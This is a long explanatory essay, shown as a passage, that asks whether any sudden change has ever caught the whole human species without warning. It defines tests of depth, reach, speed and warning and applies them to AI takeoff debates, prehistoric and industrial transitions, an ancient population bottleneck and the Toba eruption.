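# Hard and soft singularities: has a sudden change ever caught the whole human species without warning?

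## What are hard and soft singularities?

In the study of humanity's long-term future, a singularity is a change after which the earlier rules no longer let anyone understand or predict human life. Some writers sort such changes by pace. A soft singularity happens slowly enough, or is noticeable early enough, for people to adapt during it. A hard singularity affects the whole human species faster than people can respond and without usable warning. Both kinds can lead to the same outcome.

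"Hard singularity" and "soft singularity" are informal terms with no agreed source, and writers use them in conflicting ways. Whether a hard singularity has ever happened depends on the definition, since a loose one would include every disruptive invention and a very strict one would exclude every possible event. The history of the word "singularity" itself is better documented.

### Where the word comes from

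The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled talking with von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing, about the accelerating progress of technology. That progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

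Ulam and von Neumann were both mathematicians, and "essential singularity" is a mathematical term. It means a point near which a function takes nearly every value, rather than approaching a single value or growing steadily to infinity. In the same obituary, Ulam wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. A function can't be extended through an essential singularity this way. So the remark was probably about extrapolation failing, not necessarily about anything becoming infinite.

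It also left the cause open. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed one, an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any human at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, the machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted von Neumann and Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and made the word "singularity" popular. Vinge thought von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

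Vinge expected the idea of a singularity to become more prominent as the event approached, until everyone found it commonplace. He still expected the event itself to be a great surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who triggered it. These expectations are compatible because a society can discuss an event for decades without knowing when it will happen.

Later writers stretched the word a good deal further. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature. Four of them describe the curve of progress:

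- growth that keeps accelerating;
- technology that speeds up the making of better technology;
- progress that reaches infinity at a definite date, an idea for which Sandberg found few if any defenders;
- an inflexion point, where progress is at its fastest and begins to slow.

Two more, Good's intelligence explosion and the arrival of superintelligence by any route, concern minds. Another, which Sandberg credits to Vinge, is a prediction horizon beyond which present knowledge is no guide. The last two concern how societies hold together. One is a phase transition to a new form of organisation, as when a successor takes humanity's place. The other is a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection brings ever larger payoffs but makes the whole system less stable, until a crisis changes the dynamics.

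The most common of these, in Sandberg's view, fall into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He also draws two distinctions that apply to the whole list. A singularity may be local, when one entity or small group gets far ahead, or global, when the whole economy advances. It may also be fast or slow, on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history.

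AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, says the word "singularity" is used inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers now rarely use it. Company heads still do. In July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the world was now in the singularity, but he also described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

### Hard and soft

Even careful accounts of the singularity disagree about how fast it would happen. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) found that these accounts all combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, but that the transition takes a few hours in some and decades in others. "Hard" and "soft" are meant to name this difference, though not everyone uses them that way.

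*The Singularity*, a page on TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia of storytelling devices, uses "soft singularity" for technologies that cause an unforeseen phase change in society, such as the steam engine, motor transport and computers. In a hard singularity, people stop existing as people, for instance because they are turned into radio waves. This distinction depends on what happens to humanity and has little to do with how fast the change is. According to the page, the terms can also be confusing because "hard" science fiction usually means fiction that is faithful to known science, and by that standard the soft singularity is the harder of the two.

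The terms hard and soft *takeoff* are better established. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) described a soft takeoff as one that takes years, perhaps with its exact beginning and end in dispute. A hard takeoff might be over in less than 100 hours, "without obvious precursors". He compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it quite possibly beyond any rational planning. His description contains much of the definition that opened this section, including the short duration, the lack of signs in advance, and the lack of any chance to plan. It doesn't explain how to apply the idea to changes unrelated to AI, some of which take much longer than 100 hours.

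### The four tests

Four properties, taken separately, do that job.

Depth is how much of life changes. A worldwide failure of the telephone network that lasted one day would be sudden, nearly universal and quite possibly without warning, but people would be living as before by the end of the week. It would have no depth, so it would be neither a hard nor a soft singularity.

Reach is the share of the species that a change affects before anyone can respond. If a change overwhelms one city in a month but takes a century to cross the oceans, it is hard for the people of that city but soft for the species, because everyone else can learn from what happened there.

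Speed is less simple, because whether a change is fast depends on how long the people affected need to notice it, decide what to do about it and do it. The natural measure of speed is therefore the ratio between how long the change takes and this response time.

$$\text{speed ratio} = \frac{\text{time the change takes}}{\text{time to notice} + \text{time to decide} + \text{time to act}}$$

Above one, people can finish adapting before the change has run its course. Below one they cannot, and the change is hard on this test. (A smaller number means a faster change, which takes a little getting used to.)

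The idea is older than the terms. In *Can we survive technology?*, an article for *Fortune*, von Neumann (1955) observed that human reaction times and habits fix most of the time scales on which society works. Faster technology had therefore enlarged the area that processes covered more than it had shortened them, and that area was now reaching the limit set by the size of the Earth. He feared that with nuclear weapons, even minor inventions could prove decisive before anyone could devise a countermeasure. The weapons case is a speed ratio below one, and the remark about area concerns reach.

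Writers on AI have mostly measured takeoff speed in calendar time instead. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He chose these ranges with people's ability to react in mind, since decades would give governments time to act. But a takeoff's length doesn't always determine how well people can react. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that came out of a 2019 summer programme for AI safety researchers, gives an example in which the first human-level AI consists of simulated people who share humanity's aims and think very fast. A transition of a few days could then remain under control, because the simulated people could do so much thinking in that time. The post proposes measuring speed by how much useful work people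 can do in the interval. Tobias Baumann, in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, also tries to define soft and hard takeoff more precisely. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* credits him with two alternatives to clock time: economic time, which adjusts for the rate of growth, and political time, which adjusts for the rate of social change.

A comment under *Redefining Fast Takeoff* rightly objects that nobody knows how much work would be enough, and that the amount people can do grows in an emergency, as factory output did in the Second World War. The speed ratio has the same weakness. Historians can look at how long people took to respond to a past event, but for a future event the ratio's denominator is a guess, and quite possibly a pessimistic one.

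The ratio also depends on whose response time is used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cheap medicine doubles the healthy human lifespan and spreads to nearly everybody in ten years. A household notices it within a year, spends another year deciding what to do, and takes three more to rearrange its savings, careers and decisions about when to have children. Its response time is five years, so the ratio is 10/5, or 2, and the change is soft for the household.

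The same country's laws on pensions, inheritance, life sentences and copyrights that last for the author's life plus seventy years are all based on the old lifespan. Courts and ministries need four years to find out which rules no longer make sense, eight to agree on new ones, and eight to bring those into force and work through the old cases. That is twenty years in total, so the ratio is 10/20, or 0.5, and the same ten-year change is hard for the legal system.

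The household's figure is too optimistic, though, because people often have to wait for institutions before they can adapt. The family cannot really settle its savings, for example, until someone settles the pension rules. So the response time that matters most is that of the slowest institution essential to daily life. If we included nonessential institutions, every change would count as hard, because some committee is always too late.

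That leaves warning, which works by starting the clock early. If people learn of a change some years before it begins, they have those years as well as the duration of the change itself. On speed and warning together, then, a change is hard only if

$$\text{warning time} + \text{time the change takes} < \text{response time}.$$

If the legislators in the example had known of the medicine ten years ahead, they would have had twenty years for a twenty-year job, which is just enough. But a warning is usable only from the day when the people who would have to act believe it and know roughly what to prepare for, which may be long after someone first gives it. Vinge's commonplace idea, with no date attached, would be a weak warning by this measure, but it would still be of some use because people can make some preparations without knowing the date.

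### Fast, discontinuous and unforeseen

In everyday speech, a "sudden" change may be fast, a break with the trend, or a surprise. Much of the argument about singularities comes from treating these properties as one. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous, because people often confuse the two. *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"* distinguishes three things, which are a jump away from the earlier curve, a steep slope, and a short time on the calendar.

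*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes Katja Grace's definition of a discontinuity, an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what one would expect from the past trend. The size of the jump is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. Deciding how to extend the trend takes judgment, so two careful people can disagree about whether there was a jump.

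Three invented cases show that each property can turn up alone.

In a hypothetical city, the population has doubled every year for a decade, and the census office publishes the figures. The next doubling will take one year, but building a sewer system for the newcomers takes four. The growth is fast because the ratio of doubling time to building time is only a quarter. It is also exactly on trend, so it would not surprise anyone who reads the census.

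Suppose the record for the longest bridge span has risen by ten metres a year for a century. A government then announces a span a thousand metres longer than any other and spends fifteen years building it. On opening day the record rises by as much as it did in the previous hundred years. This is a large discontinuity, but everyone saw it coming years ahead and had time to prepare without hurrying.

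A hypothetical preservative in flour would lower fertility very slightly each year for eighty years. Nobody foresees the effect, but a doctor notices it after thirty years, and millers take another five years to replace the preservative. The change would take eighty years and the response takes thirty-five, a ratio of about 2.3, so people deal with it in time.

A steady process can also look like a jump to the people watching. Sandberg gives a model of this, based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly, as $a + bt$. Sandberg assumes that observers barely notice differences far below the human level but are very sensitive to differences near it, so the growth they perceive is more like $e^{a+bt}$. They see little change for a long time and then a leap, even though machine intelligence grew at a constant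 rate throughout.

Schools of thought differ over which of these properties they expect. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted singularity writers into three camps and pointed out that their strong claims contradict one another. The first expects fast change without surprise, because technology follows smooth curves that let people predict with fair precision when new inventions will arrive. The second holds that the future is absolutely unpredictable after the creation of smarter-than-human minds. The third expects self-improvement to accelerate like a nuclear chain reaction and perhaps depart from any smooth curve, which would make the first camp's dates worthless. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but denies that there will be a break.

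*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes AI researchers for saying "slow" when they mean smooth, since a smooth takeoff may well end at an earlier date. Policy makers who hear "slow" could conclude that they have plenty of time.

A hard singularity has to be fast and come without usable warning, but it can be continuous. Growth like the port city's, even if perfectly smooth, would qualify if it happened to the entire world and nobody had kept a census.

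### Could anything qualify?

Read literally, the definition of a hard singularity may be impossible to meet. The "whole species" includes small groups in the Amazon and the Andaman Islands who avoid all outside contact, and most changes short of extinction would not reach them. The "no warning" condition is even harder to meet, because millions of people write down fears and prophecies, and somebody will have described almost anything in advance. If one uncontacted village or one forgotten pamphlet is enough to disqualify a case, history contains no hard singularities by definition, and there is no reason to look for one.

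The problem with a looser definition is that it can include events that happen every few years. According to Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the training company Singularity University uses the word more or less as a synonym for rapid disruption, as when digital photography became more useful than film.

It seems better to treat each test as a scale.

| Test | What to estimate | Mild | Extreme |
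|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | How much of what people know about getting food, earning a living, raising children and settling disputes stops working | One trade or habit changes | Almost none of the old knowledge helps |
| Reach | Share of living people affected before a response is complete | One city or region | Nine in ten or more |
| Speed | Time the change takes, divided by response time | Well above 1 | Well below 1 |
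| Warning | Usable warning time, as a share of response time | All of it | Close to none |

The threshold of nine in ten is arbitrary. It was chosen so that a single uncontacted village cannot decide whether an event qualifies, and so that a catastrophe confined to one continent does not count. Similarly, a prophecy does not count as a warning if no one able to act on it believed it.

Adding the four estimates into a single score would let enormous depth make up for modest reach, so the destruction of one society could count as a catastrophe for the species. But survivors elsewhere could still notice, decide and act, and a hard singularity by definition leaves nobody able to do so. The four estimates therefore have to stay separate, and a historical event that is extreme on three of them and mild on the fourth is a near miss.

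## Were the great transitions in human life sudden?

Three changes stand out for how deeply they altered human life: the appearance of modern human behaviour, the move from foraging to farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Scholars have called each of them a revolution, but later evidence has lengthened the estimated time each one took.

### Modern human behaviour

Archaeologists use "modern behaviour" for a set of habits that includes art, ornaments, bone tools, specialised hunting and long-distance trade. According to the older "human revolution" model, these habits appeared suddenly and almost simultaneously across Africa, Asia and Europe between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. Its supporters took this as a sign of a cognitive advance, perhaps a reorganisation of the brain and the origin of language. If they were right, the species has already been through something close to a hard singularity,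 because the change was extremely deep, reached nearly everyone and allowed no possible warning.

McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, disputed the dates. The earliest fossils of people with modern bodies come from Africa and the Levant and are more than 100,000 years old, so the model implied that such people lived for over 50,000 years without behaving like us. McBrearty and Brooks attributed this gap to a Eurocentric reading of the evidence. In the African Middle Stone Age, which ran from about 300,000 to 40,000 years ago, they found blades, bone tools, processed pigment, decoration and the use of fish and shellfish, all tens of thousands of years before the supposed revolution. These appeared at sites far apart in space and time, not together as the model required. They concluded that people in Africa developed these behaviours gradually and later carried them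 elsewhere.

*The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* describes a few developments spread over nearly 30,000 years. People were piercing shells for ornaments and mixing ochre into pigments from around 100,000 years ago. By about 80,000 years ago they were engraving geometric patterns on plaques at Blombos Cave in South Africa, and by 72,000 years ago they were hardening materials in fire at nearby Pinnacle Point.

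Europe looked different because the new behaviour arrived there with new people. *Tracking the emergence of the Upper Palaeolithic in western Asia and Europe* describes at least two movements of *Homo sapiens* into the region, the first between 54,000 and 43,000 years ago. It also describes both populations and tools being replaced at almost the same time over large areas. A European cave can therefore hold one people's tools directly above another's, which looks like a burst of invention if the cave is considered on its own.

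Some researchers still argue that modern human behaviour appeared suddenly. *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort*, a study of southern African stone tools, summarises the main positions. Richard Klein argues that it arose abruptly in Africa about 50,000 to 40,000 years ago because of a favourable mutation affecting the brain. McBrearty and Brooks argue that it accumulated over a long period starting 200,000 to 150,000 years ago, while Nicholas Conard argues that it had several origins in different parts of the world, each on its own timescale.

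But even Klein's version is slow by the standard that matters here, because a mutation can spread only through children. In the simplest textbook model, each copy of a gene raises its carrier's expected number of surviving children by a fraction $s$, and a new gene takes roughly

$$T \approx \frac{2}{s}\,\ln(2N)$$

generations to spread through a population of $N$ people. Suppose the population is 10,000 and the advantage is 5%, which is very large for a single gene. The gene then needs about 400 generations, or some 10,000 years. (That this matches the length of Klein's window is luck, since both inputs are guesses.) Anyone living through it would have noticed, at most, that some families were doing rather well.

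The African evidence also counts against a quick, purely cultural revolution, which might have been possible because ideas can spread faster than genes. In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) reviewed the finds region by region and concluded that decades of research had found no threshold at which the full set of innovations appears. Innovations began at different times in different regions, lasted for different lengths of time, and sometimes led to no further development.

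Scerri and Will also think that "gradual" is the wrong word. They find long periods in which nothing accumulates, which fits neither a steady climb nor a leap. In their account, people had similar mental abilities throughout, but populations varied in size and in how well they were connected. The scattered groups took many millennia to reach a critical mass, after which innovations built on one another.

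Even if the revolution came suddenly once a critical mass was reached, different regions would have to have reached it at very different dates, so the change would not have affected the whole species at once.

### Farming

Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, date the start of the agrarian revolution to between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago and its end to between 5,500 and 3,000 years ago, a span of 4,500 to 9,000 years. The end point is late because they include the use of animal power and the complex division of labour that food production made possible. Counting only the first planting of crops would give a shorter period, but it would also describe a much smaller change.

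People in the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America took up farming independently, in some cases thousands of years apart.

Even within one region, domestication was slow. Wild wheat and barley drop their grain when it ripens, which makes it hard to harvest. Rare mutants hold on to it. People who cut the stalks and sowed part of what they brought home favoured the mutants without meaning to. But they weakened this effect by cutting some of the crop before it was ripe and topping up their seed from wild stands. Archaeologists who have counted the two kinds of grain at ancient sites think the mutants needed at least a thousand years, and perhaps two or three thousand, to become the normal crop. Farming then took about 2,500 years to spread from Greece to Britain, an average of roughly one kilometre a year.

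The transition to farming may not count as soft, because people can't respond to a change until they notice it, and nobody notices a trend that takes four thousand years. If a response can't begin until somebody sees the whole trend, then the transition was complete before any response had begun, and one of the slowest transitions in history would count as hard.

But people can adapt to a change without seeing the whole of it, and a soft singularity can still be one that nobody chose. A family that sowed a little more barley than its grandparents did made only a small adjustment. Those families never had a chance to decide whether they wanted to end up as farmers. By the time a valley's population had grown too large to feed without grain, going back to foraging would have starved most of it.

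### How fast was the Industrial Revolution?

The Industrial Revolution is a harder case because it was much shorter. Grinin and colleagues date it from the late fifteenth century to the early nineteenth, but in the traditional account, British output rose sharply within a few decades of the spinning machines of the 1760s and 1770s.

In the 1980s two economic historians, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, made that account much less dramatic by recalculating British growth during the period and getting lower figures. If output per person grew more slowly to reach its known nineteenth-century level, it must have started from a higher one. Britain was therefore already fairly rich by the middle of the eighteenth century, and a good deal of growth must have happened earlier. On estimates of this kind, output per person grew by about 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, or 21% over a working life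 of forty years. That would have been a real gain, but a bad harvest or a war could hide it for years.

Crafts later revised his estimates to reflect newer evidence that more people worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than he had assumed. This meant that fewer workers joined industry afterwards, so more of its growth must have come from higher output per worker. He raised his estimate of growth in output per worker, though not as far as the pre-1980s estimates, and judged that the slow-growth view remained "basically intact". Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, looked for breaks in a series from 1270 to 1913. They found a trend of zero growth per person until the 1660s and then two accelerations, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after it.

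Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, came at the question from wages and population, which are among the best-measured quantities over such a long period. Their starting point is that land is fixed, so more workers on the same land means lower wages unless something else improves. In logarithms, and leaving out their later refinements,

$$w_t = \varphi - \alpha\, l_t + a_t$$

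where $w_t$ is the real wage, $l_t$ the number of workers, $a_t$ productivity and $\varphi$ a constant. The number $\alpha$ measures how strongly extra workers push wages down. One way to estimate it is from the Black Death and the plagues that followed, which cut England's population in half by 1450 and raised wages sharply. With $\alpha$ in hand, anyone who knows wages and population can solve for productivity.

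Between 1300 and 1630, England's population fell and recovered while wages rose and fell back, and both ended almost exactly where they had started. Productivity can't have grown much, or wages in 1630 would have been higher for the same number of people. During the seventeenth century, wages became too high for the old relationship between population and wages to explain. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Even at the fastest rate, productivity would take about 140 years to double.

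The estimated size of the final acceleration depends heavily on the model. Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) quotes the abstract of an early draft, which had growth of 4% a decade until 1810 and then a "rapid acceleration". The published paper has a gentler break, and one reason a break can shrink is the way the model treats land. As coal and steam replaced firewood, animal feed and muscle, land mattered less to production, so $\alpha$ fell. Extra workers then pushed wages down less, so less productivity growth was needed to explain why wages held up while the population grew so fast. Bouscasse and colleagues report that without this adjustment they would find a much larger break in 1810.

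This is partly a matter of labels, because output growth did speed up, whether the credit goes to productivity or to the falling importance of land. There is also no consensus on the level of productivity. An earlier series by the economic historian Gregory Clark put English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues put it 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. The case for a slow Industrial Revolution is still fairly strong, because several methods support it even though their results differ on much else. All these figures are for Britain or England, and Great Britain had about 1% of the world's people in 1800, so however fast the change was there, it had reached a small share of humanity by then.

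### Did people at the time notice?

Some people noticed the Industrial Revolution while it was happening. In 1811 English textile workers began breaking the machines that threatened their trades, and the government sent soldiers against them. But almost nobody noticed that sustained economic growth had become possible.

The economic historian E. A. Wrigley, writing for VoxEU, defines the Industrial Revolution by growth fast enough to double total output every half-century or less. Output per person grew more slowly because the population was also growing. Wrigley finds it remarkable that the best-informed observers of the time firmly ruled out such a transformation. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all expected growth to run out.

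The economists had a good argument. Wrigley (2003) calls the economies they knew "organic", meaning that almost every material people valued came from plants or animals, and therefore from land. Food, cloth, timber, leather and most fuel competed for the same fields. A growing population had to cultivate worse soil or work the good soil harder, and each further effort returned less, so growth made further growth harder. Times Higher Education's *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise* summarises Wrigley's case that this accurately described earlier periods of industrial advance. The economists went wrong because coal was removing the constraint as they wrote.

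The Industrial Revolution came with almost no warning. Britain's best forecasters considered the right question and carefully reasoned that no great change was coming. The term "industrial revolution" came into common use only towards the end of the nineteenth century. The change was soft only because it took so long. If it had taken five years, the same economists would have been just as confident beforehand, and nobody would have had time to correct them.

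### The singularity that already happened

This failure of prediction is one reason to say that the singularity is behind us. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued this in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short blog post that he called a "semi-crank pet notion". In his view the singularity was the Industrial Revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and it was over by the end of 1918. He argues that this period had the features people expect of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially and so unpredictably that even geniuses failed to foresee its long-term course. The change disoriented people and transformed their surroundings, minds and societies. Old limits of distance and time disappeared, and humans became entangled with machines. Vast, inhuman systems for processing information, which Shalizi identifies as markets and bureaucracies, emerged and kept expanding.

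The argument works well against anyone who thinks a singularity must lie in the future. The Industrial Revolution qualifies by the definition used here, and the rules of Malthus and Ricardo are a good example of earlier rules that stopped working. But every item on Shalizi's list concerns how deep or unpredictable the change was. He doesn't claim that it happened faster than people could respond, and by his own dates they had almost 130 years, if the long nineteenth century begins in 1789 as it usually does.

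His end date is also too early for much of the world, because most people alive in 1918 still lived by farming. Equitable Growth's *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* takes up the idea but divides the history into two stages. The first, from 1750 to 1870, opened up the possibilities, and the second, from 1870 to 2010, set the patterns of life that are likely to spread. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, the vast majority of people in the early nineteenth century lived in what we would now call extreme poverty, and today fewer than 10% do.

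### Clocks and empires

In 2011, Chris Magee of MIT and Tessaleno Devezas of the University of Beira Interior in Portugal asked how people had coped with earlier changes of this kind. The network scientist Arbesman brought their answer to a wider public in 2012 in *Why the Singularity won't be as big a deal*. Magee and Devezas studied Portugal's expansion during the fifteenth century, measured by the share of the Earth's surface it controlled, and the precision of clocks over roughly the last thousand years. Both grew exponentially, and both crossed what might be called a singularity threshold, when the Portuguese empire came close to spanning the globe and when clocks began to measure intervals too short for humans to perceive.

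Magee and Devezas concluded that societies had absorbed these changes without major disruption. They conceded that people resisted and had to adapt, but they found no mention of "clock riots". The large changes also seemed to them to have taken less than a generation within a given community. Arbesman concluded that humans are very adaptable and that rapid change is less overwhelming than people fear.

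Two cases are very few, and these two were not chosen at random. They are also odd choices for testing depth. Cutting a clock's error from a tenth of a second to a thousandth takes it past the limit of human perception but doesn't change a baker's day. The steps that changed daily life came much earlier and at much lower precision, when towns began to ring bells for working hours. Cloth workers in fourteenth-century Flanders and northern France fought with their employers over these bells.

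Riots are a poor measure because they can only occur where people connect the harm with its cause. Someone who lost land because precise clocks let ships reach the coast cheaply had no reason to blame a clock. Much of the effect of these clocks was felt at sea and overseas. Until the eighteenth century sailors had no reliable way of finding their east-west position, and many ships got lost. *The marine chronometer* (Miotto, 2025) describes how an accurate ship's clock solved this problem and changed patterns of trade and the growth of cities around the world. The underlying study, *Solving the longitude puzzle* (Miotto and Pascali, 2025), also links colonisation to the chronometer.

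The Portuguese case has a worse problem, because it measures how Portugal adapted and not how the people it reached did. *Portuguese Imperial Science, 1450–1800* (Fontes da Costa and Leitão, 2008) describes an expansion that began in North Africa in the first decades of the fifteenth century, went down the African coast and across to Brazil, and reached the Indian Ocean, Southeast Asia and the China seas in the early sixteenth. Lisbon had a century to adapt to these changes, and most of them were welcome there. The first Portuguese ships reached Malacca, the richest port in Southeast Asia, in 1509, and a Portuguese fleet captured the city in 1511, so the sultanate had only two years to understand a new kind of enemy and rearm. "Absorbed" would be a strange word for what happened in the Americas, where epidemics accompanied European conquest.

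So the finding supports a narrower conclusion than Arbesman's: societies that lead a fast change and profit from it can often absorb it within a generation.

### Slow for the world, sudden for the village

The example of Malacca suggests a more general objection. A transition may take thousands of years to spread across the world and still be abrupt in each place it reaches. Perhaps the great transitions look slow only because we see them from so far away.

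For the species as a whole, the margins are large in the two older cases, even though the table uses a deliberately pessimistic response time of 100 years.

| Transition | Time taken | Speed ratio | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern behaviour, on Klein's dates | 10,000 years | 100 | None |
| Farming, on the dates of Grinin and colleagues | 4,500 to 9,000 years | 45 to 90 | None |
| Industrialisation, 1750 to 2010 | 260 years | 2.6 | None at the start |

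Dates from 50,000 years ago often carry an uncertainty of a thousand years or more, so archaeologists can't tell a local change that took fifty years from one that took five hundred. People in some valleys may well have taken up ornaments or long-distance trade within a lifetime. But dating errors couldn't make a simultaneous worldwide change look as staggered as the record does. The gaps that Scerri and Will describe between regions of Africa, and those between the first farmers in different parts of the world, are mostly far larger than the errors.

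The rest of the objection is correct. Geneticists who have compared ancient skeletons conclude that Britain's later population descended mostly from farmers who arrived about 6,000 years ago, rather than from locals who learned to grow wheat. Modern humans expanded out of Africa around 70,000 years ago, and by about 40,000 years ago all the other kinds of human they met, including the Neanderthals, were extinct. That process was slow overall, but the last Neanderthal band in a particular valley may have had very little time to understand why the others had disappeared.

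Does that make these transitions hard? For the people in their path, often yes. For the species, no, because people further along can hear about the change before it arrives. If the change travels at speed $v$, news of it travels at speed $u$, and a village lies at distance $d$, then

$$\text{warning time} = \frac{d}{v} - \frac{d}{u}.$$

Farming spread across Europe at a speed $v$ of about one kilometre a year. If stories about the farmers and their animals spread at fifty kilometres a year, foragers 100 kilometres away would have had 98 years' notice. Many of them still lost their way of life, so the notice was not always usable. They may have had nowhere to go, or been unable to guess what the stories meant.

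Others made better use of the warning they had. Japan's rulers heard that Britain had defeated China in the First Opium War, and in 1842 they withdrew a standing order to fire on foreign ships. They were still unprepared when American warships arrived in 1853, but within about fifty years Japan had industrialised far enough to defeat Russia. Latecomers to industry have generally changed much faster than Britain did, and the fastest tended to have the most warning. South Korea's output per person doubled in about eleven years from 1966, which is abrupt by historical standards. But South Koreans could see from a dozen countries that had already industrialised roughly what factories, cities and schooling would do to family life.

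That pattern held because $u$ was much larger than $v$. Farmers moved on foot with their herds, and factories needed machines, fuel and trained workers, so a traveller or a letter could get there first with the news. As the two speeds approach each other, the warning time shrinks towards zero, however far away the village is.

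## Has a disaster ever struck the whole species without warning?

Farmers and factories spread more slowly than news about them, but some dangers spread at least as fast as the news. Volcanic ash can cross an ocean before any traveller does, and a messenger who brings word of an epidemic may also bring the infection. Hard singularities are therefore more likely among disasters than among changes in how people make a living.

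### A population crash 930,000 years ago

The oldest candidate predates *Homo sapiens* by more than half a million years. In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied the genomes of 3,154 living people. They concluded that human ancestors had dwindled to about 1,280 breeding individuals by around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for about 117,000 years. According to Popular Archaeology's *Genomic model suggests population decline in human ancestors*, the team thinks that about 98.7% of the population disappeared at the start of the bottleneck, which implies an earlier population of roughly 100,000 breeding individuals.

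Wherever people's genomes differ, some people carry a newer variant. Geneticists count how many of these variants turn up in one copy, in two copies, and so on. A population's past size affects these counts. Hu's team wrote a program, FitCoal, that looks for the population history whose expected counts best match the real ones.

But very different histories can produce almost the same tally. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, took the tally that the proposed crash would produce and used another program, mushi, to find a smoother history, with a mild decline and no crash, that fitted it about equally well. When they gave FitCoal the tally from the smooth history, it reported a sharp crash, while two programs that use more of the information in the genome came close to the true history. Deng and colleagues also thought it odd that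 Hu's team had found the crash only in the ancestry of African populations. Africans and non-Africans shared their ancestors until less than 100,000 years ago, so both should show it. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a model with the crash fits the data worse than one without it.

The original team still defends its result. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations*, tested both programs against ten billion simulations. Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026) reports that FitCoal matched the simulated tally in 194 of 215 categories and recovered a simulated crash that mushi missed. The team also now finds no significant difference between African and non-African populations, which would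 remove one of the objections. But recovering a simulated crash doesn't answer the main objection, which was that FitCoal finds crashes that never happened.

Even a real crash may not have affected everyone. In the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, Chris Stringer points out that fossils from the period turn up in many parts of the world, so the effects may have been local. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, propose that our ancestors split into two populations about 1.5 million years ago, which mixed again about 300,000 years ago. They find a severe bottleneck, but much earlier and in only one of the two populations. Scally also told Taub (2024), in *Did Humans Almost Go Extinct 900,000 Years Ago?*, that the genetic differences between living people reveal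 very little about events more than roughly 200,000 years ago, a limit that presumably applies to his own model as well.

The population stayed small for 117,000 years, but the fall itself could have been much quicker. Genetic evidence this old can't distinguish a crash within one lifetime from a decline over several thousand years. But one bad decade would not keep a population small for nearly 5,000 generations, so a lasting cause, such as a colder and drier climate, seems more likely than a sudden disaster.

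### Toba

The eruption of Mount Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago was probably the largest that humans have ever witnessed. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose linked it to genetic signs that everyone alive descends from a small population. He proposed that a "volcanic winter" had killed most of humanity.

Toba easily passes the tests of speed and warning, but it is a weak candidate on depth. *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption* (Park, Lane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ash came out over 9 to 14 days and that some of it fell as far away as Africa, where people had no way to know the cause.

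Park and colleagues examined mud from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania. Each year the lake lays down a dark layer in the wetter months and a pale one, made mostly of algae shells, in the main dry season. Cool, windy dry seasons stir up nutrients and make the pale layer thicker. Just above the Toba ash, a faint dark layer follows a thick pale one, which suggests a cool dry season followed by poor rains. The lake had recovered by the third year. The team estimates that the drought lasted less than two years and that temperatures fell by about half a degree Celsius, well within the normal variation of the surrounding centuries.

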